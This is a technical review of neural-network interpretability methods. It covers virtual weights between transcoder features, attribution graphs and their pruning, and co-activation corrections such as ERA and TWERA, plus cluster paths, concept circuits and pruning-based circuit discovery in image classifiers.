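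Two standard deviations may be a low threshold for a rare feature. Suppose a target is active on one token in 1,000, always with an activation of 10. Its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.32, so a change of 0.64, or 6% of its normal activation, would count as strong. Droste and colleagues don't specify which tokens they use for the standard deviation, but the median effect in the experiment with state features was 40.6 standard deviations, which is hard to explain unless they include the many tokens on which a feature is inactive. Some of the 38,125 strong effects may therefore be quite small.

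The low recall may arise because the cosine uses the target's decoder direction, while the test depends directly on its encoder direction. The test measures the target as soon as the MLP's output joins the stream, before any other head or MLP runs. If the update has activation z and writes along direction d, removing it changes the target's input by −z(e · d), where e is the target's encoder direction. Two features with a low decoder cosine can therefore still have a strong link. (The SAE also keeps only the 100 largest activations per token, so removing an update can affect a target by changing which features are kept.) Taking the dot product of the update's decoder direction and the target's encoder direction would match this test more closely and need no more data than the decoder cosine.

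## Weights between learned features, corrected by how often the features fire together

Transcoders let us compare what an earlier feature writes with what a later one reads, which is more direct than comparing two decoder directions. Composition scores measure the same alignment between attention heads, and transcoders extend this measurement through the MLPs.

### The virtual weight between two features

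Let e be a feature's encoder vector, which reads the stream just before an MLP, and let d be its decoder vector, which writes to the stream just after it. Suppose feature i is in an earlier layer than feature j. Feature j's activation on a token is

a_j = ReLU(e_j · x + b_j),

where x is the stream at that token, b_j is a constant, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. One of the terms that add up to the stream is a_i d_i. Feature i therefore contributes

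a_i (d_i · e_j)

to the input of feature j. The dot product d_i · e_j is the virtual weight V_ij between the two features. It depends only on trained weights, while a_i depends on the text. If d_i = (1, 2, 0) and e_j = (0.5, 1, 3), the virtual weight is 0.5 + 2 + 0 = 2.5. On a token where feature i has an activation of 4, it adds 10 to feature j's input, and where feature i is inactive it adds nothing. A negative virtual weight means that feature i pushes feature j down.

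Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, see this separation as the main reason to prefer transcoders to SAEs for tracing circuits. Two SAE features on either side of an MLP connect only through its nonlinear neurons, so the connection's strength changes with the input. Patching one prompt may show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames would do the same on another prompt.

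The size of a virtual weight depends partly on how its source feature is scaled. If we halve all of feature i's activations and double its decoder vector, every virtual weight V_ij from feature i doubles, but the transcoder's output and the product a_i V_ij stay the same. A ranking by virtual weight alone can therefore favour features with long decoder vectors and small activations.

Features also connect through attention heads. If a head moves information from one token to another with attention weight α, feature i at the first token contributes α a_i (e_j · OV d_i) to feature j at the second, where OV is the head's output-value matrix. The factor e_j · OV d_i is again fixed by the weights, but α and a_i both depend on the text.

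Dunefsky and colleagues also take the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, which shows how strongly each token would directly activate the feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small's first MLP, the top tokens are "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it probably responds to Eastern European surnames. *Circuit Insights* (2025) presents WeightLens, which interprets features from their weights, without a dataset or a language model to write the explanations. WeightLens matches or outperforms existing methods on features that do not depend on context.

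That condition may exclude most features. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random transcoder features from layer 15 of Pythia-410M and found 41 interpretable, but only six of those seemed to fire on a particular token regardless of context. *Circuit Insights* pairs WeightLens with CircuitLens, which explains how a feature's activations arise from interactions between components. CircuitLens cannot work from weights alone, because activations exist only for a given input.

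### Searching backward for the strongest paths

To find out why a feature fires on a particular token, Dunefsky and colleagues search backward through the model:

1. Run the model on the prompt and store its activations. Start with a reading vector f equal to the feature's encoder vector.
2. Score every earlier transcoder feature at the same token by its activation times f · d. Score every earlier head and source token by the attention weight times f · OV x, where x is the stream at the source token. Score the token embedding by its dot product with f.
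3. Extend the path with each of the N highest-scoring candidates.
4. Replace the reading vector. For a feature, the new vector is (f · d)e, and for a head it is the attention weight times OVᵀf.
5. Compare the extended paths, keep the best N, and repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.
6. Merge the saved paths into a graph. A link's score is the sum over the distinct paths that use it, with shared stretches counted once.

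Step 4 passes the contribution backward. Suppose feature B has an activation of 5 and a virtual weight of 2 on the target, so it contributes 10. Feature A has an activation of 3 and a virtual weight of 1 on B, so it contributes 3 of B's 5. With the new reading vector, A's score is 3 × 1 × 2 = 6, which is the part of B's contribution that came from A.

The search can miss the strongest path because it prunes at each step. Suppose N is 1, and features A and B contribute 5 and 4 to the target. Ten earlier features each provide a tenth of A's contribution, while a single feature provides all of B's. The strongest two-step path goes through B and has a score of 4, but the search drops B in the first round and then finds only paths with a score of 0.5. The search also ranks candidates by their signed scores, so it tends to drop features that push the target down.

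Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether such paths reveal what a feature does. They chose random features from layer 8 of GPT-2 small and tried to interpret them without reading any text on which the features fired. For feature 355, the paths from the current token led back to features for semicolons, and the paths through attention heads led back to features for an opening bracket, surnames and years. They guessed that feature 355 fires on semicolons in citations, and the examples on which it fired most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is a good test of an interpretation because the evidence that confirmed it played no part in forming it, but it doesn't test whether any one path was necessary.

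On the greater-than task, the search found features in MLP 10 that receive information through head 9.1, in agreement with earlier causal work. The weights are also consistent with this. The features in the first MLP with the strongest virtual weights through that head include some for two-digit numbers, although only 100 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers.

The researchers also ran an ablation on 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17". They kept the k features in MLP 10 whose activations varied most and set the rest to zero, then did the same with neurons. With fewer than 24 features, the transcoder preserved the behaviour better than the same number of neurons did. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance because that feature raised the scores of all years about equally. Even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP.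 The result supports using features as units, but they did not ablate the links between features.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) extended this approach to much larger dictionaries. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of every MLP from that layer onward. They trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

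When the largest of these dictionaries replaces all the MLPs of the 18-layer model, the top prediction stays the same on about half of a set of test prompts, all of which the original model gets right with less than 80% confidence. To explain a particular prompt more accurately, Ameisen and colleagues add the dictionary's errors back in as constants and freeze the attention patterns and layer normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. The substitute then reproduces the model's output exactly, but this isn't evidence that it works in the same way, because the added constants guarantee the match.

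Freezing makes each feature's input a simple sum, up to the threshold at which the feature turns on. The attribution graph has nodes for the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the candidate outputs. The link from source s to target t has the weight

A_st = a_s w_st,

where w_st adds up every route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, either straight along the stream or through frozen attention heads. The link weights into a feature add up to its input. Error nodes send links but receive none, so a path that reaches one cannot be traced any further.

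Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. The researchers prune them as follows:

1. Take the absolute value of every link weight, and divide the weights into each node by their total so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix A.
2. Multiply these shares along every path and add up the products. The matrix B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I does this for all paths at once, because Aⁿ covers the paths with n links.
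3. Rank the nodes by their influence on the output, and keep the top nodes that together have about 80% of the total.
4. Recalculate the influences in the smaller graph. Score each link by its share times the influence of the node it enters, and keep the links that account for about 98% of the total score.

This avoids the greedy search's mistake. In the example with ten features behind A and one behind B, the feature behind B gets an influence of 4/9 and each feature behind A gets 1/18. With the default settings, pruning typically removes about 90% of nodes and 99.8% of links.

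The table shows how pruning changes the graph for one prompt where the model has to complete an acronym. Completeness is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph explains, counting pruned nodes as unexplained.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it much easier to read but raises the unexplained share from 13% to 30%. The lost part consists of many weak contributions, which could matter together. Also, if a node raises two features, one of which pushes an output up and the other pushes it down by the same amount, its net effect is zero, but the pruning gives it a high influence because it takes absolute values.

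More basically, freezing attention leaves out why the model attends to a particular token. In a text where "Aunt Sally" appears early and "Aunt" appears again at the end, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph shows that information about "Sally" came from the earlier token, but not that attention went there because "Aunt" preceded it. The graph has only value routes, so it could not contain the key link into an induction head or the query link into a name mover that the Mary-and-John circuit needs.

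Ameisen and colleagues suggest scoring pairs of features, one from each token position. Each pair contributes a_s a_t (d_sᵀ QK d_t) to a head's attention score. If 100 features are active at each position, a single head has 10,000 such terms for one pair of tokens. Several heads may also jointly perform one function, so explaining each head separately could mislead.

To test the graphs, the researchers turned off each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. They froze attention during these tests too. Ameisen and colleagues note that such experiments are almost bound to confirm direct links, because a change in one feature's output reaches the next feature by simple arithmetic. The correlation is therefore mainly useful as evidence about effects that pass through intermediate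 features, and is little help in judging whether attention would have changed in an ordinary run.

### Adjusting virtual weights for joint firing

Virtual weights could describe how features interact on any prompt, whereas an attribution graph describes only one, but Ameisen and colleagues found virtual weights hard to interpret. Many of the strongest links to and from a feature for naming a game involved features with no obvious relation to games. The virtual weight between two features can be large even if they never fire on the same token, in which case the link never carries a contribution from one active feature to another.

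They propose two corrections that multiply the virtual weight by a measure of joint firing. Expected residual attribution, or ERA, is

ERA_ij = E[1(a_j > 0) a_i] V_ij.

The average E runs over all tokens, and 1(a_j > 0) is 1 where the target fires and 0 elsewhere. Weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main meaning, so the other correction gives more weight to tokens on which the target fires strongly. It is called target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

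TWERA_ij = (E[a_j a_i] / E[a_j]) V_ij.

Suppose the target fires on ten of 1,000 tokens, with an activation of 4. Sources A and B both have a virtual weight of 2 on the target. A fires on eight of the ten tokens with an activation of 5, while B fires only on tokens outside those ten. Source C has a virtual weight of 0.2 but fires on all ten with an activation of 50.

| Source | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
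|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.08 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.10 | 10 |

For A, E[a_j a_i] is 8 × 4 × 5/1,000 = 0.16 and E[a_j] is 10 × 4/1,000 = 0.04, so TWERA is (0.16/0.04) × 2 = 8. This is A's average contribution to the target's input when the target fires. Both corrections remove B, even though it has the same virtual weight as A.

The two corrections can disagree. Suppose another target fires on ten tokens, once with an activation of 9 and nine times with an activation of 1. One source fires only on the first of these tokens, and a second source fires only on the other nine. Both sources have an activation of 1 when they fire and a virtual weight of 1 to the target. ERA gives the second source a score nine times higher than the first, while TWERA gives both 0.5.

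Sorting by TWERA made the game feature's links easier to interpret and kept the most sensible ones from the original list. Its weakness is that some links with tiny virtual weights get very high scores, as source C shows and as Ameisen and colleagues also saw in practice. So besides removing large but unused weights, TWERA moves frequently active features up the list. Easier interpretation also doesn't show that the new order reflects the links' causal effects.

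Another option is to study only features that are active on a narrow set of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues ran 10,000 addition prompts covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features that fired on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining virtual weights made sense. For instance, features that promote answers ending in 5 receive input from features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. This method doesn't require two linked features to fire on the same prompt, so it can keep links that ERA and TWERA set to zero.

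### Why unused weights arise

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains how such links can arise even if the features are correct. A model can represent more features than its stream has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Because the directions overlap, a connection between one pair of features creates unintended connections between others.

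A network whose only task is to copy three features through two dimensions can place their directions 120° apart. The virtual weight from each feature to its own output is then 1, as it should be, but the weight to each of the other outputs is cos 120° = −0.5. If one feature is active, the other outputs receive −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero, so the result is still correct. If two are active, each of their outputs receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 instead of 1. A network with three dimensions would not need the −0.5 weights.

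Olah and colleagues trained networks of this kind with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They considered two definitions of interference. One compares each virtual weight with the weight that a network without the compression would learn. The other measures how the loss changes when a virtual weight is removed, and counts the weight as interference if it does not reduce the loss. In two networks that differed only in their random seed, the useful weights were positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

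In that simple network, large weights were mostly useful and small ones mostly interference. Olah and colleagues therefore built a second network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated pattern of connections to learn. In this network, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no threshold on the virtual weight could separate them. They compared four quick scores, including versions of expected and target-weighted attribution, with the measured effect on the loss. The scores looked much more promising for recovering the total benefit of the useful weights than for finding every one of them. They stress that all these results are preliminary.

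### Effectiveness and helpfulness in a one-layer model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a transformer trained on real text and code. The model has one layer, four attention heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added the transcoder's error back to the output. The model has no layer normalisation, so every virtual weight is a fixed product of matrices.

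The virtual weights connect tokens and their positions to features and outputs, features to outputs, and pairs of tokens or positions through attention scores. There are about 331 million of them, more than 100 times the original model's 2.9 million parameters. Turner and colleagues examined how much each weight changes the model's predictions and whether the change improves them.

Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the predictions. It estimates the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight w from a source with activation s to output token j, the formula is

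effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)],

where p_j is the probability that the model gives to token j. Suppose two sources each fire on 1% of tokens with an activation of 1. One has a weight of 3 on a token with a probability of 0.0001, and the other has a weight of 1 on a token with a probability of 0.3. Their effectiveness is about 0.0000045 and 0.00105. The smaller weight is more than 200 times as effective because it affects a token that the model considers plausible.

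Helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For weights to an output, the change on each token is

log(1 − p_j (1 − e^(−sw))), plus sw if token j is the correct answer.

If sw is 1 and p_j is 0.3, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.21 when another token is correct and raises it by 0.79 when token j is correct. The weight helps on average if token j is correct more than 21% of the time when the source is active. A weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so even estimating whether it helps on average can take a lot of text.

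In the ACETYLCHOLINE example, the largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight is always harmful. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the best weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and the correct answer, "E", second. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, however, the largest weights promote sensible continuations and suppress European words even without correction.

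Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly sampled weights over a billion tokens. About 47.6% were helpful on average and 12.7% had no effect. Only 2.43% of the weights provided 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% provided 99%. The total benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total damage from the harmful ones.

Measuring helpfulness for all 331 million weights would take too much computation, so the researchers pruned by effectiveness instead. The table shows the increase in loss on text not used for scoring.

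| Virtual weights kept | Approximate number | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

The original loss is 3.38, compared with 8.32 for random guessing, so even the pruning in the last row loses only 1.4% of the model's improvement over guessing. Pruning by the size of the virtual weight did much worse. The small loss is good evidence that one can discard most of these links together without much effect on ordinary text. However, 50 million links is still 17 times the number of parameters in the original model, and performance suffered badly when the researchers kept only 1%.

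Effectiveness also doesn't reliably separate helpful weights from harmful ones. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful. Effectiveness can therefore be used to find weights that change the output, but picking out the useful ones still requires measuring the loss.

Even a useful score for individual weights may not explain a circuit, as one feature shows. The feature fires on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. These weights are irrelevant because position information also arrives through attention and almost exactly cancels the direct input. Attention to code supplies similar positive input at line breaks and at other whitespace, but strong negative weights from the other whitespace tokens keep the feature from firing on them. These negative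 weights rank near the top by effectiveness. A list of the largest positive weights would show position inputs that cancel out and omit the negative weights that restrict the feature to line breaks.

### Real links that co-activation discards

Suppression is the clearest case in which a real link looks unused. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people and places suppress a group of features that represent being unable to answer. If the suppression is complete, the two groups never fire together, so ERA and TWERA are zero for the links between them.

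ERA gives a score of zero to a link whose source keeps the target off. For links into features, Turner and colleagues avoid this by calculating what the target would have done without the source. Suppose a feature fires when its input exceeds 5. Other components supply 6 and a suppressing source subtracts 3, so the feature is off. Removing the source raises the input to 6 and turns the feature on, and the counterfactual calculation registers a change of 6 in the feature's activation. This calculation has to be repeated for every weight wherever its source is active, so it takes more computation than multiplying V_ij by a stored average.

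The effectiveness formula for links to outputs can still underestimate suppression. Suppose a source contributes −5 to a token whose probability is 0.001. The formula gives an effectiveness of about 0.012 on tokens where the source is active. Removing the source would raise the token's probability to about 0.13, and the actual KL divergence is also about 0.13, more than ten times the estimate. This may help explain why negative weights from features to outputs were the only group for which pruning by effectiveness did not clearly outperform pruning by size.

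Rare links can also get low scores, even when they are strong. Suppose a target fires on one token in 100, always with the same activation. A common source contributes 0.1 every time the target fires, so its TWERA is 0.1. A rare source fires on one token in a million, and when it does, it contributes 5 and is the only reason the target fires. Its TWERA is 5 × 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0005, which is 200 times lower. Averaging over the tokens on which each source fires would rank the rare source higher, but its average would depend on very few examples. Balcells and colleagues faced the same difficulty with correlations between rare features.

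If two linked features rarely fire together, the sample may not include any case where they do. Ameisen and colleagues used about 150 million tokens to check which virtual weights in their 18-layer model connect features that ever fire together. Many of the largest positive weights connected features that never did so in that sample. If two features fire together once per 150 million tokens on average, and each occurrence is independent of the others, a sample of that size has a 37% chance of missing them. The chance is higher in real text, because related tokens tend to occur in the same documents.

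Effectiveness and helpfulness have the same bias by design. A link that is essential to a behaviour seen once in ten million tokens barely affects the average loss, so pruning by either measure would probably remove it. Researchers would have to score the links on prompts chosen to produce that behaviour. A link that is harmless on ordinary text may also matter on unusual inputs. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They are not certain that alignment work can ignore these weights.

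### What the dictionary leaves unexplained

All these scores describe a model in which a dictionary replaces the MLPs and imperfectly reproduces their outputs. The normalised reconstruction error of Ameisen and colleagues' largest dictionaries is about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", 61% of the influence on the output traces back to the input tokens, and the rest starts at error nodes. When Haiku refuses a disguised request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so the graph can't show how the model recognised the request.

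A dictionary may also divide the model's work too finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Links to a single feature for saying "during" would therefore explain only some of the cases. They grouped related features by hand to deal with this, so the circuit depends partly on their judgement.

Cross-layer transcoders also shorten paths. When the model has to complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders give a path through seven Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders replace these with features in the first layer that write directly to many later layers. The shorter path is easier to follow, and the longer one may only repeat the same information. But the per-layer graph also contains Copenhagen and Denmark features that strengthen each other, and the shorter graph hides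 this interaction. If the original model works that way, the shorter path misrepresents how it reaches the answer.

Ameisen and colleagues compared the substitute model with the original by disturbing both in the same way, with attention frozen. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The changes differed considerably more in later layers, especially in size. A short path in an attribution graph is therefore better supported than a long one, even if every link in both has a high score.

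## Activation clusters and concept circuits in image networks

Researchers have also used activation similarity to study image classifiers. One method groups images that produce similar activations, so that a person can inspect a few typical routes through the network instead of thousands of individual images. Another links neurons in neighbouring layers that respond to the same images.

Most of these classifiers are convolutional networks, in which each layer produces a stack of channels. A channel is a grid of activations that shows where in the image a pattern occurs. A kernel is a small matrix of weights that connects one channel to a channel in the next layer.

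### Describing an image by its clusters

The first method goes back to İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022), in *PathFinder*. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, developed it further and added ways to measure how well it works. The procedure leaves the trained network unchanged:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the activation vectors at each chosen layer.
2. In each layer separately, group the vectors with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres so that each is the average of the vectors nearest to it.
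3. For a new image, find the nearest centre in each layer and list the cluster numbers in order.

The resulting list is the image's cluster path. The table shows an example for a network with three layers, each with two neurons and two clusters.

| Layer | Centre 0 | Centre 1 | Image's activations | Squared distances | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | (1, 1) | 1 and 5 | 0 |
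| 2 | (2, 2) | (5, 0) | (4, 1) | 5 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (4, 4) | (3, 3) | 13 and 2 | 1 |

The image's cluster path is 0→1→1. Each cluster describes a whole layer, so the path isn't a chain of components, and the step from cluster 0 to cluster 1 doesn't identify which neurons sent a signal or which received it. The method shortens the list of routes a person has to examine, but it doesn't delete or test any connections.

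İrsoy and Alpaydın applied the method to a network that recognises handwritten digits with 99.25% accuracy, using 30 clusters in its second layer and 15 in its third. Four cluster paths covered 97.3% of the zeros. They started in four different clusters, which matched four ways of writing a zero, and all passed through the same cluster in the third layer. The four writing styles are more informative than the shared cluster, because an accurate network has to separate the digits by its last layers. Rare paths also revealed unusual cases, such as zeros that passed through a cluster made up mostly of sixes.

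### Faithfulness and stability

Kroeger and Bindschaedler measure faithfulness by training a random forest to predict the network's answer from the cluster path alone. A high score only means that the cluster path predicts the answer, because the method involves no ablation, unlike tests of a circuit's faithfulness.

The test used a network that sorts photos of faces into five hair types. With five clusters in each of four layers, the cluster path predicted 81% of the network's answers. The final layer's clusters alone predicted 71%, and the three earlier layers together predicted 78%. Increasing the number of clusters in the final layer to 15 raised the 81% to about 90%, but it also tripled the number of possible cluster paths, from 625 to 1,875. The final layer contains the scores that determine the answer, so dividing it more finely comes close to recording the answer. The 78% is therefore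 better evidence that the earlier clusters capture something relevant.

Stability is the share of layers in which an image stays in the same cluster after a small change. Suppose such a change to the image in the table moves its second-layer activations from (4, 1) to (3.4, 1). Centre 0 is now the nearest, so the cluster path becomes 0→0→1 and the stability is 2/3.

For the face classifier, moderate random noise reduced agreement to 90% and accuracy to 93%. Accuracy here probably means the share of predictions that did not change, because it is 100% for unaltered photos even though the network gets only 87% of test photos right. Rotating, shifting and rescaling the photos at the strongest settings reduced agreement to 77.4% and accuracy to 90.4%. At 77.4% agreement, a photo changes cluster in almost one of the four layers on average.

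Kroeger and Bindschaedler see this as an early warning that the network's internal processing has shifted before its answers have. It could also be an effect of the clustering, because an image can cross a cluster boundary in any of four layers, and an image that starts close to a boundary can cross it with a tiny movement.

### A shortcut the clusters can reveal

For a clearer test, Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a small network to distinguish cats from dogs and gave it an easy shortcut. In 90% of the training images, they added a red patch to cats and a blue patch to dogs. The network reached 96.5% accuracy on similar images but only 54% when the patch colours were random, so it had learned the colours and little about the animals. Three cluster paths covered almost all of a sample of 10,000 images:

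| Cluster path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | Nearly all blue |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | Nearly all red |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Mixed colours |

The clusters follow the patches closely, which would help someone who suspected a shortcut, but they can also miss differences between groups. In the table, the images with mixed colours share their first three clusters with the red-patch cats and separate only in the last layer. The network computes each layer from the one before, so the activations in the third of these layers must already have differed between the two groups, but the two clusters in that layer were too coarse to show it.

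The method can also summarise larger models. In a vision transformer trained on about 1.2 million images, Kroeger and Bindschaedler used 20 clusters in each of three layers and 100 in the last, which allows 800,000 cluster paths. Only 28,712 occurred, and the 1,000 most common covered 47% of the images. Some concentration is inevitable because each layer depends on the previous one. Still, a person could inspect the 1,000 groups of images that follow these paths.

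A variant of the method uses rare cluster paths to flag unfamiliar images. For each of three networks, it ranked a familiar image as more typical than an unfamiliar one about 97% of the time. The researchers chose the number of clusters using a set of random images that was also one of the seven test sets, so the result on that set may be too favourable.

### Linking neurons into concept circuits

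Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, connect individual neurons instead of grouping images. They use "neuron" to mean a whole channel in a convolutional network. For a given image, they look for several small circuits, each meant to represent one visual concept. Two scores determine whether a neuron links to one in the next layer.

The sensitivity score measures how much a source neuron influences each target neuron in the next layer. The method sets the source neuron to zero, recomputes the next layer, and records how far each target's activation falls. It counts any rise as zero and divides each fall by the sum of the falls. If three targets fall by 6, 3 and 1 and a fourth rises by 2, their scores are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The fourth target gets no link even though the source was suppressing it, so these circuits can't include inhibition.

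The semantic flow score measures shared meaning. It takes the images that activate each neuron most strongly and calculates

shared images / number of images in the source's set.

If each set has ten images and four appear in both, the score is 0.4.

To build a circuit, the method starts from a root, a neuron whose activation on the given image is in the top 1% across the dataset. It adds every next-layer neuron that passes the thresholds for both sensitivity and semantic flow, then repeats the search from the new neurons until it finds no more links. It sets the sensitivity threshold by fitting a statistical distribution to the highest scores, usually those above the 90th or 95th percentile. The semantic flow threshold is the average score in the target layer.

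That average may be a very low threshold. If each set contains ten of 50,000 images, two unrelated neurons will share 0.002 images on average. If most pairs are unrelated, a pair could pass by sharing a single image.

The sensitivity score already measures the effect of an intervention, although only over one step. The similarity score then discards some of the links that passed this test. Kwon and colleagues consider a strong link between neurons with unrelated images spurious because it is hard to interpret, but the source did affect the target. Removing the link makes the circuit easier to read but may leave out part of the computation. The sensitivity score can also miss real links when a second source keeps the target active.

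For a photo of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, including circuits for the sky, flags and a clock. Another example circuit goes through channel 861 in four successive blocks. Like a transformer, ResNet-50 mostly adds each block's output to that block's input, so part of this circuit may just be a signal that persists in the same channel.

### Ablating the concept circuits

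Kwon and colleagues ablated all the neurons in an image's circuits and compared the effect with ablating the same number of random neurons or neurons outside the circuits. The table gives the average logit over 100 images.

| Network | Intact | Circuits ablated | Random neurons ablated | Outside neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
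| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

The circuits contain neurons that matter for these images. But the comparison with random neurons favors the circuits, because the roots are unusually active by definition and many random neurons will be nearly inactive. A fairer control would ablate equally active neurons that the method did not link. The researchers also describe the circuits as complete because ablating outside neurons does little harm, but they ablated only as many outside neurons as the circuits contain. They would have to ablate every outside neuron to test whether the circuits are enough on their own.

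Loosening the sensitivity threshold added neurons but did not make the ablation much more damaging. Kwon and colleagues suggest that only a small part of the network is involved in processing a given image. Another possibility is that most of the damage comes from ablating the roots, since they stay the same at every threshold.

A test in the last block of ResNet-50 evaluates the links more directly. Removing links in order of sensitivity lowered performance, and restoring them in the same order raised it. An earlier method that scores links by activation times gradient did slightly better on this test, but it produces one circuit for a few example images, whereas Kwon and colleagues' method can separate several concepts in one image. In a study with 33 participants, 70% judged the new circuits more meaningful and diverse than those from the Visual Concept Connectome, an older method that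 connects concepts within a single class. The study measured how well people can interpret the circuits, but not whether the network uses them.

In one example, ResNet-50 classified a photo of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. When the researchers turned off a circuit whose images looked like soccer balls, the logit for the correct breed rose.

### Pruning to preserve one channel

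Older methods search for a small part of the network that keeps a chosen response almost unchanged. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, did this for single channels. They wanted the smallest set of kernels that minimises

Σ |original activation − activation after pruning|

over a set of images. They did not retrain the remaining weights, so the network can't learn a new solution.

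The method scores each kernel separately because testing every set of kernels is impossible. The preferred score multiplies the kernel's output by the gradient of the target channel with respect to that output, then averages the absolute values over positions in the image. This estimates how much the target would change without the kernel. The method adds up each kernel's scores over 2,000 images and keeps the highest-scoring kernels. Three scores of this type performed about equally well in several networks, and all three performed better than ranking kernels by the size of their weights.

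In the most extreme example, the researchers reduced the 12,864 kernels leading to one channel of AlexNet, an early image classifier, to 13, or about 0.1%, and the channel's activations still correlated closely with the originals. The remaining circuit seems to respond mainly to a magenta dot. Other channels deteriorated after much less pruning. In a version of AlexNet trained to have sparser weights, all 896 channels tested kept a correlation above 0.99 with half their kernels removed, but results varied widely when the researchers kept 20% or fewer. Correlation also doesn't measure scale. If pruning halved every activation, the correlation would still be 1, but the next layer would receive a different input.

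Hamblin and colleagues then asked whether a channel always responds for the same reason. One AlexNet channel responds to both terriers' faces and metal cylinders. They pruned the network once to preserve the channel's response to terriers and once to preserve its response to cylinders. At some levels of pruning, each circuit kept the response it was meant to preserve but lost the other. The two circuits shared most of their first-layer kernels but diverged in later layers. When they instead pruned for two random halves of the images, each containing both terriers and cylinders, the two circuits were nearly the same. Two images can therefore activate the same channel through largely different links.

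### The critical-pathways objection

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, had already argued that preserving a network's output is not enough to explain it. A pruned network can give the same output using neurons that were inactive when the original network processed the image. In networks with ReLU activations, an inactive neuron contributes nothing to the output, so a neuron that becomes active only after others are removed can't explain the original output.

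Suppose two active neurons have values p = 2 and q = 3. The next layer computes m = ReLU(q) and n = ReLU(p − q), and the output is m + 1.5n. In the original network, m is 3 and n is 0, so the output is 3. If we remove q, m becomes 0 and n becomes 2, and the output is still 3. The pruned network gives the same output, but computes it through p and n instead of q and m.

To show that this can happen on a large scale, Khakzar and colleagues designed a pruning algorithm to cause it. At each step, the algorithm removes the active neuron that seems to matter least, but never removes an inactive one. They ran it on the image classifier VGG-16 with 1,000 images, keeping 10% of the neurons. About 69% of the neurons it kept had been inactive in the original network.

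They designed the algorithm to fail, so this result shows only that the pruning objective allows such solutions. They also tested an existing method that gives every neuron an adjustable gate and closes as many gates as it can while preserving the output. When all gates started fully open, about 8% of the selected neurons had originally been inactive. The selection differed more from the original active neurons when the gates started at random values.

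Khakzar and colleagues proposed selecting neurons by their contribution to the original output, measured for example as activation times gradient. An inactive neuron always scores zero on this measure, so the method necessarily does well on a test that counts inactive neurons. A separate test restricted the network to 2% of its neurons and searched for an image that maximised its response. For a photo of figs, the neurons selected by contribution produced an image of figs, while those selected by pruning produced something like noise, except for the gate method when its gates started open.

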